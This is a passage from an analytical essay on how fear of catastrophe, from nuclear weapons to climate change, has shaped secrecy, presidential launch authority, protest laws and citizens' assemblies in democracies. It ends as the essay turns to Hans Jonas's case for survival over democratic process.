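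The theory fits the rules for launching nuclear weapons less well, because a few officials settled those rules among themselves, so the speakers and the audience were largely the same people. Buzan and Wæver partly allow for this, because they expect a long-lasting threat to produce permanent institutions that no longer have to justify their measures each time. Since such arrangements never depended on the public's fear, they can remain in place after it fades.

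### Information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of the bomb from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which many people saw as a victory for democracy. Early drafts of the bill had a section on the "dissemination" of information, which Congress renamed "control". The act also created a category called "restricted data", which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons and their explosive material until the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out at home, whereas a document normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret". Anyone who passed it on to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

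Cremer and Kemp argue that nuclear secrecy eroded democratic control of the military and may have done little to stop the weapons from spreading. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied at the Los Alamos laboratory. But Fuchs had left Los Alamos before the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took effect, so his case doesn't show that the Act failed. Nobody can say how many other countries it slowed down.

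The harm to democracy is easier to document. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to withhold documents about experiments on humans if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits, reasons that had nothing to do with protecting weapon designs. In January 1950 President Harry Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb after a debate among a few officials and scientists. Voters learned of the decision when he announced it.

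Courts stayed open throughout, but the size of the danger affected their rulings. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", and temporarily banned the article. A free-press claim would look small beside the end of the world, however unlikely the article was to cause it. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information, and the magazine printed the article.

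Congress replaced the Act in 1954 but kept the category of restricted data, which remains in law and has no sunset clause. Officials have since released much of the information it covered.

### Fear of the bomb and fear of communism

The loyalty investigations of the late 1940s and 1950s did more direct damage to civil liberties. Truman ordered the screening of federal employees in 1947, and loyalty boards could rely on informants whom the accused never got to question. The historian Landon Storrs cites estimates of 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations among federal workers by 1956. Congressional committees, states and private employers ran their own purges. Senator Joseph McCarthy, after whom the period is named, did not join in until February 1950.

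The timing of the Red Scare is consistent with the bomb having caused it, but doesn't prove that it did. Senator Joseph McCarthy made his first famous speech about communists in government days after the arrest of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, and less than five months after Truman had announced the Soviet test. In 1953 the government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, who had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

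But Americans had purged communists before the atomic bomb existed. The government rounded up thousands of suspected radicals in 1919 and 1920, and the House committee that investigated "un-American activities" dates from 1938. Most of the teachers, actors and union officials who lost their jobs after the war had never had access to atomic secrets. The investigations also weakened while the nuclear danger was growing. The Senate censured McCarthy in December 1954, and the Supreme Court restricted prosecutions of communists in 1957, by which time both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs.

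Britain also had the bomb, was easier for Soviet bombers to reach, and had sent Fuchs to Los Alamos. But its government vetted civil servants on a much smaller scale than the American government did, and no British politician led a campaign like McCarthy's.

Most Americans do not seem to have panicked either. In a large national survey directed by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer in the summer of 1954, fewer than 1% of respondents mentioned communists in the United States when asked what worried them, and about 8% mentioned world problems, including the danger of war. Yet many were willing to deny communists the right to speak or teach, though local community leaders were more tolerant than the general public. Fear of communism probably drove the purges, and the bomb made them worse by making a single spy seem capable of dooming a country.

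### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The bomb also led some liberals to favour extreme measures. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. Between 1945 and 1948 he repeatedly suggested that the United States, while it alone had the bomb, should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

Russell reasoned that two hostile powers with atomic bombs would eventually fight and destroy civilisation. He thought only an international authority with a monopoly on such weapons could prevent that, and he did not expect Stalin to accept one unless threatened. It would be safest to threaten him before the Soviet Union had its own bomb, so there was little time. Russell hoped Stalin would give in, but he had also considered war. In a private letter of 1948 he predicted that Soviet troops might overrun Western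 Europe, causing irreparable destruction, and wrote, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while."

During the 1950s Russell denied having supported a preventive war and called the story a communist invention. But when John Freeman asked him about it on BBC television in 1959, he said that it was entirely true and that he did not repent of it. He said he had expected the Russians to yield, but "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". He also said he had forgotten his earlier view when he denied it. He did not think he had been inconsistent, because his aim was always to prevent nuclear war, and a threat that made sense before a country had the bomb became madness once it did.

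The weak point of Russell's argument was its first step, the prediction of nuclear war. Washington and Moscow have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 and have not fought a nuclear war, although that may be partly due to luck. If Washington had followed Russell's advice and Stalin had refused, millions might have died to prevent a war that never happened. A deadline makes this kind of argument especially dangerous, because it leaves no time to find out whether the prediction is wrong.

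But Russell held no office, and democratic governments rejected the idea. The American air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, in 1950 after he talked publicly about destroying the Soviet Union's nuclear sites.

### Protest instead of obedience

The same fear that had led Russell to recommend an ultimatum later led him to join protest marches, and in 1958 he became the first president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Many others joined the protests. Fallout from hydrogen bomb tests had reached milk and children's teeth, and parents could understand that without knowing anything about nuclear strategy. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

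In the early 1980s, a second wave of protesters called for a freeze on new weapons. Around a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That November, nine states held referendums on a freeze, and voters in eight of them approved it. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap an entire class of missiles.

The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the movements much of the credit for such agreements. The movements certainly made arms control popular, but the leaders had their own reasons to agree. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending. The 1963 treaty was only a partial victory, since it reduced fallout by banning tests in the atmosphere but let testing continue underground.

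The protests matter for democracy even if they changed little about the weapons, because people who thought humanity might destroy itself organised, voted and lobbied, and few of them asked for a strong leader. Their own government put some pressure on them. The House Un-American Activities Committee summoned members of Women Strike for Peace in 1962, but the women brought flowers and babies to the hearing, and newspapers mocked the committee.

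### How the decision came to rest with the president

The American president alone can order a nuclear attack, and no popular movement has changed that. Advisers may join the discussion, but none can veto the order. The president proves his identity with a code, and the military then checks that the order is authentic and passes it to the crews. According to Cremer and Kemp, Richard Nixon once boasted that a single phone call from him could kill seventy million people in less than half an hour.

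Cremer and Kemp call giving the US president sole authority over nuclear weapons a "profoundly autocratic move" that the government justified by the threat of sudden war. That threat better explains why the arrangement lasted than why it began. The army dropped the bomb on Nagasaki in August 1945 under a standing order, without asking Truman again. The next day he barred further atomic bombing without his express permission. The rule took the decision away from generals and gave it to someone voters could remove. A secret policy paper confirmed it in 1948.

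Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States in about half an hour, speed became the main justification for giving the president sole authority to use nuclear weapons. But the need for speed sometimes spread that power to more people. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies if they couldn't reach him, because he worried that a surprise attack might kill him or cut his communications. The public learned the details about forty years later. This was arguably worse for democracy than sole presidential authority, because the commanders were unelected and voters didn't know they had the power.

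### Scarry's argument

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, calls the result a "thermonuclear monarchy". Her book of that name appeared in 2014, and she restated the case in *In the United States, Just 1 Person Has the Power to Kill* (2017). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear arms are "out-of-ratio weapons", in the phrase that Publishers Weekly's *Thermonuclear Monarchy* quotes from the book, because they let one person or a small group kill millions.
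2. People form a government chiefly to stop one another from inflicting injury, so a legitimate government must make large-scale killing hard to start.
3. The American Constitution does this in two ways. Congress has to declare war, and the Second Amendment spreads arms among the population, so that a leader who wants a war needs many people to agree to fight it.
4. A president who can launch nuclear weapons alone needs neither a vote in Congress nor an army of willing citizens.
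5. Someone who can kill millions without anyone's consent has a monarch's power, even if that person won an election.

Scarry concludes that nuclear weapons must be eliminated. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she describes the belief that government oversight makes them safe as "the biggest danger of all". Secrecy makes the problem worse, since voters cannot judge a decision they don't know about. According to W. W. Norton's summary of *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, the public will not learn whether presidents from Ford to Obama considered using the bomb until their national security papers are released.

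The third premise is the easiest to dispute. *Bomb Control*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, finds the part about bearing arms unconvincing because the founders were thinking of rifles people could carry and cannon they could roll. But the argument doesn't need this premise, because Congress has the power to declare war whatever the Second Amendment means.

Others object that Congress has no time to vote while missiles are in the air. This is a strong reason to let a president retaliate alone, but not to let a president strike first, because whoever starts a nuclear war chooses when to start it. The same review notes that presidents have talked informally with congressional leaders about using nuclear weapons when the matter wasn't urgent, which suggests that consultation is practical. But the presidents chose whether to consult, so these talks were hardly a check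 on their power.

Defenders of the present system can also reply that elected legislators agreed to it. The 1946 Act let the president order the delivery of weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense", and Congress has funded the arsenal ever since. This is better evidence of consent than any monarch could offer, and Congress could withdraw that consent. Scarry's side can answer that a clause about delivering weapons is very different from a vote to go to war, and that legislators who approved the budgets in the 1950s did not know about all the authority the president had delegated. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the problem went beyond presidents and described control of nuclear weapons as a form of guardianship.

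"Monarchy" is still a misleading word for the system as a whole, because voters have removed presidents throughout the nuclear age, and Nixon resigned in 1974 when Congress was about to impeach him. But the word fits the decision to launch nuclear weapons fairly well. In Nixon's last days, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. Schlesinger had no legal power to block a launch order, so even this safeguard depended on an unelected official exceeding his authority.

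### What other nuclear democracies do

France has the arrangement closest to the American one. A 1964 decree gave the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the political scientist Samy Cohen titled his 1986 book on the subject *La monarchie nucléaire*. In Britain the prime minister decides, and writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has wiped out the government. Parliament can replace a prime minister at any time, which is a stronger check than an American president faces, but it could not do so within half an hour. In January 1947 a few British ministers secretly decided to build the bomb, and Parliament heard about it sixteen months later.

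In India, by contrast, only a political council led by the prime minister can authorise a nuclear attack. Since 2003, India's declared policy has ruled out using nuclear weapons first, except in response to a major biological or chemical attack. The country can decide more slowly because it plans to absorb an attack and then retaliate. The danger from nuclear weapons therefore doesn't force a democracy to put one person in charge of using them, but sharing the decision is much harder for a government that wants to be able to fire before an enemy's missiles land.

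### Attempts to limit the president

Congress recovered some of its power over war in the 1970s, in the middle of the Cold War, mainly because of Vietnam and Watergate. It passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto in 1973 and a law on secret surveillance in 1978. The resolution requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours, and generally to stop after 60 days unless Congress agrees to continue. However, a nuclear war could be over before the 48-hour report was due.

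The most direct attempt to close this gap is a bill that the Democrats Ed Markey and Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced. The Global Security Institute stresses that the idea dates from Barack Obama's presidency, so it was not a reaction to Donald Trump. The latest version, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would ban spending on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike. A strike would count as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had confirmed to the president that a nuclear attack on the United States or certain allies had taken place. It is unclear whether missiles still in flight would count as an attack, which could matter a great deal if the president had only twenty minutes to decide.

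The sponsors warn that a first strike would put the country at "existential risk" of retaliation. They use fear of catastrophe to argue for giving power back to the legislature, which is the opposite of what critics of such fear usually expect. Opponents of such limits worry that allies would doubt America's promise to defend them if a president had to win a vote first.

A declared policy of no first use would be easier to adopt than a law, and Tannenwald and Wolfsthal both argue for such a policy in the roundtable *Nuclear First Use and Presidential Authority*. But a president could drop it as easily as adopt it, so only a law would change who decides whether to use nuclear weapons first.

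The bill has made little progress. It had seven Senate sponsors when Markey introduced it in January 2025, and the last step listed in wtfvote.us' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* is its referral to the Foreign Relations Committee that day. Markey also drafted it as an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill (2025). If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, when the present session ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

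The war with Iran, which began in February 2026 without a vote in Congress, has shown how weak the existing limits are. In June both chambers voted to direct Trump to end it, the first time they had done so together since the 1973 law, according to *Reed Hails Historic Vote to Check Trump's Unauthorized War in Iran*, from Senator Jack Reed's office. The fighting continued because the resolution did not have the force of law, *Hold Fast* notes (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026). Congress had designed this type of resolution in 1973 to bind presidents without their signature, but a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 undermined it. In July the House passed another resolution by 214 to 208, and the Senate blocked a similar one hours later, Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters. The Senate rejected another in November.

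Trump said in October, "I wouldn't use nuclear," according to Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026). Later that month, the campaign group Back from the Brink accused him of repeatedly threatening to use nuclear weapons after the midterm elections, in its *Sign-on letter on Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026), and asked other organisations to join an appeal to Congress. Whatever Trump intended, his own word was the main safeguard, since no law required him to ask Congress before a launch.

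In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) look to both legislators and senior officials to restrain the president. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. But if they refused a lawful one, unelected soldiers would be overruling an elected president, and democracy would depend on their judgement instead of his.

Congress can constrain the president more firmly by withholding money, as the first-use bill would do. On 1 December 2026 three Democratic senators proposed to cut off funds for the Iran war, according to *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding* (2026), from Senator Jeff Merkley's office. They wanted to add the ban to a bill that Congress needed to pass by 11 December to keep the government funded. Unlike the June resolution, the ban would bind the president if it became law, but he could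 veto the bill, and an override would take two-thirds of both chambers.

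## Climate change, disasters and demands for control

Climate change unfolds over decades in public view, and no single order can start or stop it, so it gives governments little reason to adopt the secrecy and speed of nuclear command. Toby Ord puts the chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a thousand. Yet many people fear it as a threat to human survival. When the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. Climate change could weaken democracy through the disasters it makes worse, through fear of future warming, or through the measures states take against climate protesters.

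### Storms on small islands

Badly governed countries tend to suffer more from disasters, so it is hard to tell whether a disaster weakened a democracy or struck one that was already weak. Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022), in *Storm Autocracies*, tried to avoid this problem by studying island countries between 1950 and 2020. A government can affect how many people a storm kills, but not when the storm arrives or how strong it is. Storms therefore work as a natural experiment, because it is a matter of chance which islands they hit in a given year. A storm also crosses most of a small island, so it affects nearly the whole population. Of the 47 island countries in the data, 35 had at least one storm in that period and 12 had none.

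Rahman and colleagues explain the link between storms and autocracy as a bargain. People who have lost their homes may revolt if nobody helps them. A government can prevent this by handing out relief, and it can restrict rights at the same time because most citizens will accept this when they depend on the relief.

Their historical example is Rafael Trujillo, who had been president of the Dominican Republic for less than four weeks when a hurricane killed 2,000 people in 1930. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees, and Trujillo organised relief quickly but kept the country under martial law until 1934, by which time he had silenced all open opposition. But Trujillo had come to power that year through a coup and a rigged election, so he was already a would-be dictator when the hurricane gave him an opportunity.

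In the year after a major storm, an island's democracy score was about 0.7 points lower than expected, on a scale from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). With a second measure of storms, based on wind speeds and storm tracks, the estimated loss after an average storm year was 0.85 points, or about 4% of the scale. Because these figures are averages, a loss of 0.7 could mean that seven islands in ten each lost one point, or that one in ten lost seven.

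The effect lasted six or seven years. Rahman and colleagues add up the losses over those years to get a total of more than five points, but that total applies to an island with two or three major storms every year, not to one with a single hurricane.

The evidence for the proposed bargain is mixed. Political rights shrank after major storms, while coups and early elections did not become more common. Foreign disaster aid rose after storms and was associated with weaker political rights, whereas ordinary development aid was associated with stronger ones. However, the study found no fall in political rights when it measured storms by wind speed, perhaps because that measure includes many small storms that require little relief. Fiji, which the study presents as a "storm autocracy", is also an awkward example, because its democracy broke down through coups in 1987, 2000 and 2006, and the study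 finds that storms don't lead to coups.

Rahman and colleagues found no effect in coastal or landlocked countries, where a storm usually misses most of the population. The island result is therefore a poor guide to what a hurricane would do to American democracy, though it may apply better to a catastrophe that strikes everyone at once. But the bargain depends on a government that can still offer help, often with money from abroad, and a global catastrophe might leave no country able to send any.

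### Disasters in larger countries

A larger country may cope with one flood and still struggle with several disasters in a row. In *Climate Change, Political Conflict, and Democratic Resilience*, Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2024) counted floods, storms, droughts, wildfires and landslides over three-year periods in 97 democracies since 1970. They argue that repeated disasters use up a government's money and its citizens' patience, which leads people to protest and the government to respond with force or a prolonged state of emergency.

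Beacham and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of disasters made substantial democratic decline almost 1.5 times as likely. The link was about as strong as the one with populist government, and stronger where the state had less capacity to respond. Country size could explain part of the link, because large countries cover more ground and so have more disasters, and some of the largest democracies, including India, Brazil and the United States, declined during the 2010s. The main analysis allows for income, polarisation and populism but not for size. However, they report that the result held up in other versions of the analysis, including one that compared each country with its own past, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

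The examples in *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test* (Beacham and Hafner-Burton, 2024) are of uneven quality. The paper describes how the authorities in the Indian state of Maharashtra arrested the leaders of farmers protesting about drought relief and restricted internet access, which fits its argument well. It also says that floods triggered the protests that brought down Bangladesh's government in 2024, but those protests began over quotas for government jobs. Germany got through terrible floods in 2021 without repression because the state could afford to rebuild quickly.

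Other research, however, links disasters with gains in democracy. Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, studied 170 countries from 1960 to 2019 and found that freedom of expression and participation in civil society improved briefly after disasters, while the fairness of elections did not change. In Mexico, then under authoritarian rule, the 1985 earthquake exposed so much official incompetence and corruption that the ruling party had to recognise opposition groups. Most earlier studies had also found democratic gains after disasters.

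These findings may be compatible, because Rydén and colleagues include dictatorships, which have little freedom to lose and plenty to gain when a disaster embarrasses the government, while Beacham and colleagues include only democracies. Peltz found no link between emergencies declared over natural disasters and decline in consolidated democracies. The danger seems greatest for democracies that are poor or have weak administrations, especially when disasters recur.

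Disasters can also weaken support for democracy. *Extreme weather events and the support for democracy* finds that exposure to drought in developing countries reduced support by 2.56%. The effect appeared only in established democracies, and only among people living near development projects funded by autocratic governments. Drought may harm democracy's reputation most where people can see what autocratic governments provide.

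Natural hazards disrupted at least 94 elections in 52 countries between 2006 and 2025, according to International IDEA figures reported in Global Government Forum's *Climate change an ‘increasing threat to democracy’, study finds* (2026). A flooded polling station isn't democratic erosion, but a government that is likely to lose may welcome a reason to postpone the vote.

### Reading about a hotter future

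Psychologists have tested how reading about global warming affects people who have never lived through a climate disaster. In 2012, Immo Fritsche and colleagues reported that reminders of the threat made Germans and Britons more authoritarian and harsher towards groups such as drug dealers and violent offenders. One of their experiments found a large effect but had only 55 participants.

Fritsche later helped run a much bigger test, which did not reproduce this result. *The Effect of Climate Change Threat on Public Attitudes* (Shanaah, Fritsche and Osmundsen, 2024) reports three experiments with 616, 587 and 535 white British people. In each, about half the participants read 18 facts about the effects warming would have on Britain, such as more deaths from heat. The rest read neutral facts about the country, such as the length of its longest river. After a pause for questions about mood and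 sleep, everyone rated various social groups and said how far they supported asylum for people fleeing rising seas or water shortages.

The climate facts upset people but did not make them harsher on average. Ratings of Muslims and Pakistanis, of climate refugees and of the "dangerous" groups from the 2012 study were much the same in both conditions. The evidence is weak for the "dangerous" groups, because most people already rated them near the bottom of the scale, which left little room for lower ratings.

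Shanaah and colleagues did find that people who doubted Britain could do much about climate change rated Muslims and Pakistanis lower after reading about the threat. The researchers suggest that people who feel helpless try to regain a sense of control through their own group, and turn against outsiders whom they see as weakening it. The effect appeared in all three experiments, but each time it was small and only just statistically significant. In two of the experiments, the researchers had originally planned to analyse a different set of minorities.

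If the pattern is real, a warning is more likely to cause hostility when it leaves people thinking their country can do nothing. In the first experiment, participants with the most faith in Britain's climate efforts rated the two minorities higher after reading about the threat.

How people respond to the climate threat also seems to depend on whether they have an authoritarian predisposition. Spaiser, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of communicating climate change threat*, showed 570 people in the UK either a six-minute video about the threat or an unrelated one. The climate video made most people angrier and more willing to act against climate change. People with an authoritarian predisposition showed less anger and less willingness to act, and their authoritarian attitudes hardened. Spaiser and colleagues think that such people don't like to blame their own leaders and so redirect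 their anger at those who don't conform. The participants were mostly women and had an average age of 33, but *Authoritarian Reactive Climate Anger Displacement Effect (ARCADE) and its Consequences* reports the same pattern in an experiment with 1,967 people surveyed by the polling firm YouGov. There, the threat also led people with this predisposition to obstruct climate policy.

This roughly fits Feldman and Stenner's theory, since the threat mainly affected people who already valued obedience. It also weakens the idea that fear of warming will create mass support for a green dictatorship. The people who became more authoritarian wanted less climate action, so a strongman who won their votes would be more likely to scrap climate policies than to impose them by decree. Neither experiment shows whether any change in attitudes lasted a month.

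Direct experience of a changing climate tends to increase support for ordinary climate policies. *Experience and Self-Interest* (2026) combines climate records with a survey of 148,712 people in 137 countries. Climate shocks made people more worried and more supportive of measures to limit warming, but only in places vulnerable to it. The effect was clearest in democracies.

Warming could still help authoritarian parties even if it doesn't make voters afraid of climate change. *Why the impacts of climate change may make us less likely to reduce emissions* argues that warming will increase inequality, migration and conflict, which already help authoritarian populists. Someone who votes for such a party because of immigration may never connect that vote with a drought abroad, so surveys about climate anxiety would miss this effect.

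### Road blockades and new laws in Britain

Some people who fear climate catastrophe break the law to make governments act, and governments have responded by restricting protest. In April 2019 the British group Extinction Rebellion blocked several sites in central London for more than a week, and police made over 1,000 arrests. Just Stop Oil began in 2022 and demanded an end to new oil and gas projects. That year its supporters threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh painting, and in November they climbed gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, on four successive days.

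Parliament passed two laws partly in response to such tactics. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 put the old offence of public nuisance into statute, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The Public Order Act 2023 made it a crime for protesters to attach themselves to objects or one another in a way that causes serious disruption. It also let courts restrict where repeat protesters may go and whom they may meet.

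Ministers argued that the existing law had failed to deter people who were willing to be arrested repeatedly. They said the public had a right to reach work or hospital, and that a small group should not be able to force its demands on everyone else by blocking roads. Prosecutors put the economic damage from the M25 protests at more than £765,000 and the cost to London's police at over £1.1 million.

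In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a founder of both groups, to five years in prison and four other people to four years each. A jury had convicted all five of conspiring to cause a public nuisance, largely because of a video call in which they recruited people for the M25 protests. Michel Forst, the United Nations special rapporteur on environmental defenders, condemned the sentences as a threat to peaceful protest. Other critics pointed out that many violent offenders serve less time. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal reduced all five sentences, cutting Hallam's to four years.

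The critics worry more broadly that laws written with one group in mind will be used against others. The Public Order Act became law four days before King Charles's coronation in May 2023. On coronation day, police used it to arrest six members of the anti-monarchy group Republic, whom they suspected of planning to lock themselves to something. The police later released all six without charge and expressed regret.

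Judges stopped one attempt to extend police powers. The House of Lords had refused to lower the level of disruption at which police could restrict a march, but in June 2023 the home secretary, Suella Braverman, lowered it by regulation to anything "more than minor". The High Court ruled the regulation unlawful in 2024, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2025.

Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, but the two acts have no expiry date. They are a fairly good example of the ratchet effect, even though Parliament passed them as ordinary laws without declaring an emergency. The fear behind them was also fear of disruption. Protesters said that climate change threatened human survival, but ministers did not use that claim to justify the restrictions.

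### Detention and raids in Germany

The German group Last Generation began gluing its members to roads in early 2022. That November, Bavarian police, with a judge's approval, held several of them for up to 30 days without trial because they had said they would block the roads again. Bavarian legislators had extended this kind of preventive detention in 2017, citing mainly the danger of terrorism, but police were now using it to prevent traffic obstruction. The Bavarian constitutional court upheld the detention rules in 2023.

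In May 2023 police raided 15 properties across Germany on suspicion that the climate group Last Generation was a criminal organisation. Investigators had also listened to calls on the group's press phone, including calls with journalists. The authorities argued that the group's members had organised repeated crimes and raised money for them, and that two suspects had tried to sabotage an oil pipeline. Critics replied that the law on criminal organisations was meant for groups such as the mafia, and that using it against Last Generation would frighten off people who had only donated or attended a meeting. Prosecutors in the state of Brandenburg charged five members under that law in 2024.

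Not all German officials saw the group as a danger to democracy. Thomas Haldenwang, then head of the domestic intelligence service, said in November 2022 that he did not consider it extremist. He said it was committing crimes but showed respect for the political system by calling on the government to act. Any party could have put the group's demands at the time, such as a motorway speed limit and cheap public transport, in its manifesto.

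### Do disruptive protesters harm moderate ones?

Public dislike of disruptive groups makes it easier for politicians to pass laws against them, but the dislike doesn't necessarily spread to the rest of the movement. In two experiments with 2,772 people, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) described a fictional movement with a moderate group and a more radical one. When the radical group used extreme tactics, participants supported the moderate group more, apparently because it looked more reasonable by comparison. More extreme aims alone did not have this effect.

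Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain shortly before and after Just Stop Oil's M25 protests of November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. A UN climate summit took place at the same time and might also explain the rise. But people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to identify with Friends of the Earth, which suggests that the protests increased support.

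In Germany, by contrast, the research organisation More in Common found that the share of people who broadly supported the climate movement fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in 2023. Last Generation's blockades took place during those years, but so did a sharp rise in energy prices and a bitter dispute over replacing gas boilers. The German survey asked about the movement as a whole, whereas the British one asked about one moderate group, so disruption could help moderate organisations slightly and still make the wider cause less popular.

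### Climate emergencies without emergency powers

Since 2019, many public bodies have declared a "climate emergency", a phrase that sounds like the start of emergency rule. The House of Commons approved a declaration on 1 May 2019, shortly after Extinction Rebellion's blockades, and the European Parliament approved one that November by 429 votes to 225. Campaigners count more than 2,300 declarations in about 40 countries, most of them by local councils.

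Almost none of these declarations suspended a right or gave the executive a new power. The British one was an opposition motion without legal force. The next month, Parliament strengthened the emissions target to net zero by 2050 through an ordinary amendment to the Climate Change Act. Many councils wrote climate plans, and some did very little. In securitisation theory's terms, the speakers announced a threat to survival and much of the audience agreed, but extraordinary measures almost never followed.

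Several German members of the European Parliament objected that *Notstand*, the German word for "emergency", recalled Nazi rule. The geographer Mike Hulme argued in 2019 that emergency language encourages people to treat climate change as a race against a deadline and to push other values aside. Climate emergency declarations have so far given little support to his worry, but the word could have a large effect in a statute even if it has none in a council motion.

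In the United States, by contrast, declaring a national emergency gives the president extra powers. Members of Congress and campaigners urged President Joe Biden to declare one over climate change, partly so that he could restrict oil exports, but he never did. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump instead declared a national energy emergency to speed up the production of fuels, including oil and gas. The Interior Department then cut some environmental reviews to about two weeks, which left the public little time to object.

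In April 2021 Germany's constitutional court found the country's plans for cutting emissions insufficient. It reasoned that if Germany used up most of its remaining emissions budget by 2030, people might have to accept drastic limits on almost every part of their lives after that. On this view, a democracy that delays climate policy makes harsh measures more likely later. The court left the choice of policies to parliament, which passed tighter targets within months.

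### Citizens' assemblies

Extinction Rebellion and Last Generation both demanded a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery to reflect the population, who hear from experts and make recommendations. Fear of catastrophe had led these activists to ask for more public participation, the opposite of guardianship. Extinction Rebellion went further and wanted the government to be "led by" the assembly's decisions, which would raise its own democratic problem because voters could not remove the assembly's members.

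Real citizens' assemblies have only given advice. Six committees of the House of Commons set up Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members met in 2020. *Democracies that fail to act on climate change face 'existential' threat* (Goering, 2021) reports that the members rejected limits on travel but supported better public transport and higher taxes on people who fly often or far. Kevin Casas-Zamora, the head of International IDEA, told Goering that such assemblies can produce policies that the public accepts and lobbyists have less chance to influence. He said that cutting emissions is "not something governments do by decree" and needs a society's conviction.

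That reading is hopeful and rests on little evidence. The British members had heard weeks of expert testimony, so their moderation doesn't show what frightened voters would choose without that testimony. An assembly can also disappoint people if the government ignores it. France set up a climate convention of 150 citizens in 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter" and accepted 146 of the 149, but his government weakened or dropped many of them. In February 2021, the members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had followed their proposals.

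## The argument that survival outranks democracy

Citizens' assemblies take months, and governments are free to ignore their advice. Someone who thinks humanity has little time left could conclude that democracy is the wrong tool for the job. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Human extinction, or the permanent ruin of civilisation, would be an immense loss that nobody could put right afterwards.
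2. Democracies are too slow, or their voters too badly informed, to prevent it.
3. A government with much stronger powers would prevent it.
4. Life under that government would be no worse than the danger.

The conclusion is that people should accept the stronger government. It depends on all four premises, so the argument fails if any of them is false. Three philosophers have come close to making this argument, though none quite endorses it.

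### Jonas and the duty to be afraid

Hans Jonas left Germany in 1933, and the Nazis later murdered his mother at Auschwitz, so he knew what tyranny meant. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he argued that technology had given people the power to end human life, and that ethics therefore needed a new first duty, to ensure that humanity continues in a form worthy of the name. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) reports that scholars generally trace the precautionary principle to this book. The principle is, roughly, that people shouldn't wait for full proof before acting against a serious danger.

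Jonas called his method the "heuristics of fear". *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, explains that it has two parts. First, people should use forecasts to imagine an invention's consequences vividly before anyone builds it. Second, they should train themselves to fear for future generations, because a calamity that will strike strangers in two hundred years doesn't frighten people by itself. Where forecasts conflict, Jonas gave more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of hope. He thought that people may gamble with their own lives but have no right to gamble with the existence of humanity.

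Jonas expected that survival would require austerity, and he doubted that voters would choose it. He thought a well-intentioned, well-informed tyrant could impose it. He also wondered whether politics might need a "new Machiavelli", who would teach in secret, and the "dangerous game of mass deception", modeled on Plato's noble lie, a myth that rulers tell citizens for the good of the city.

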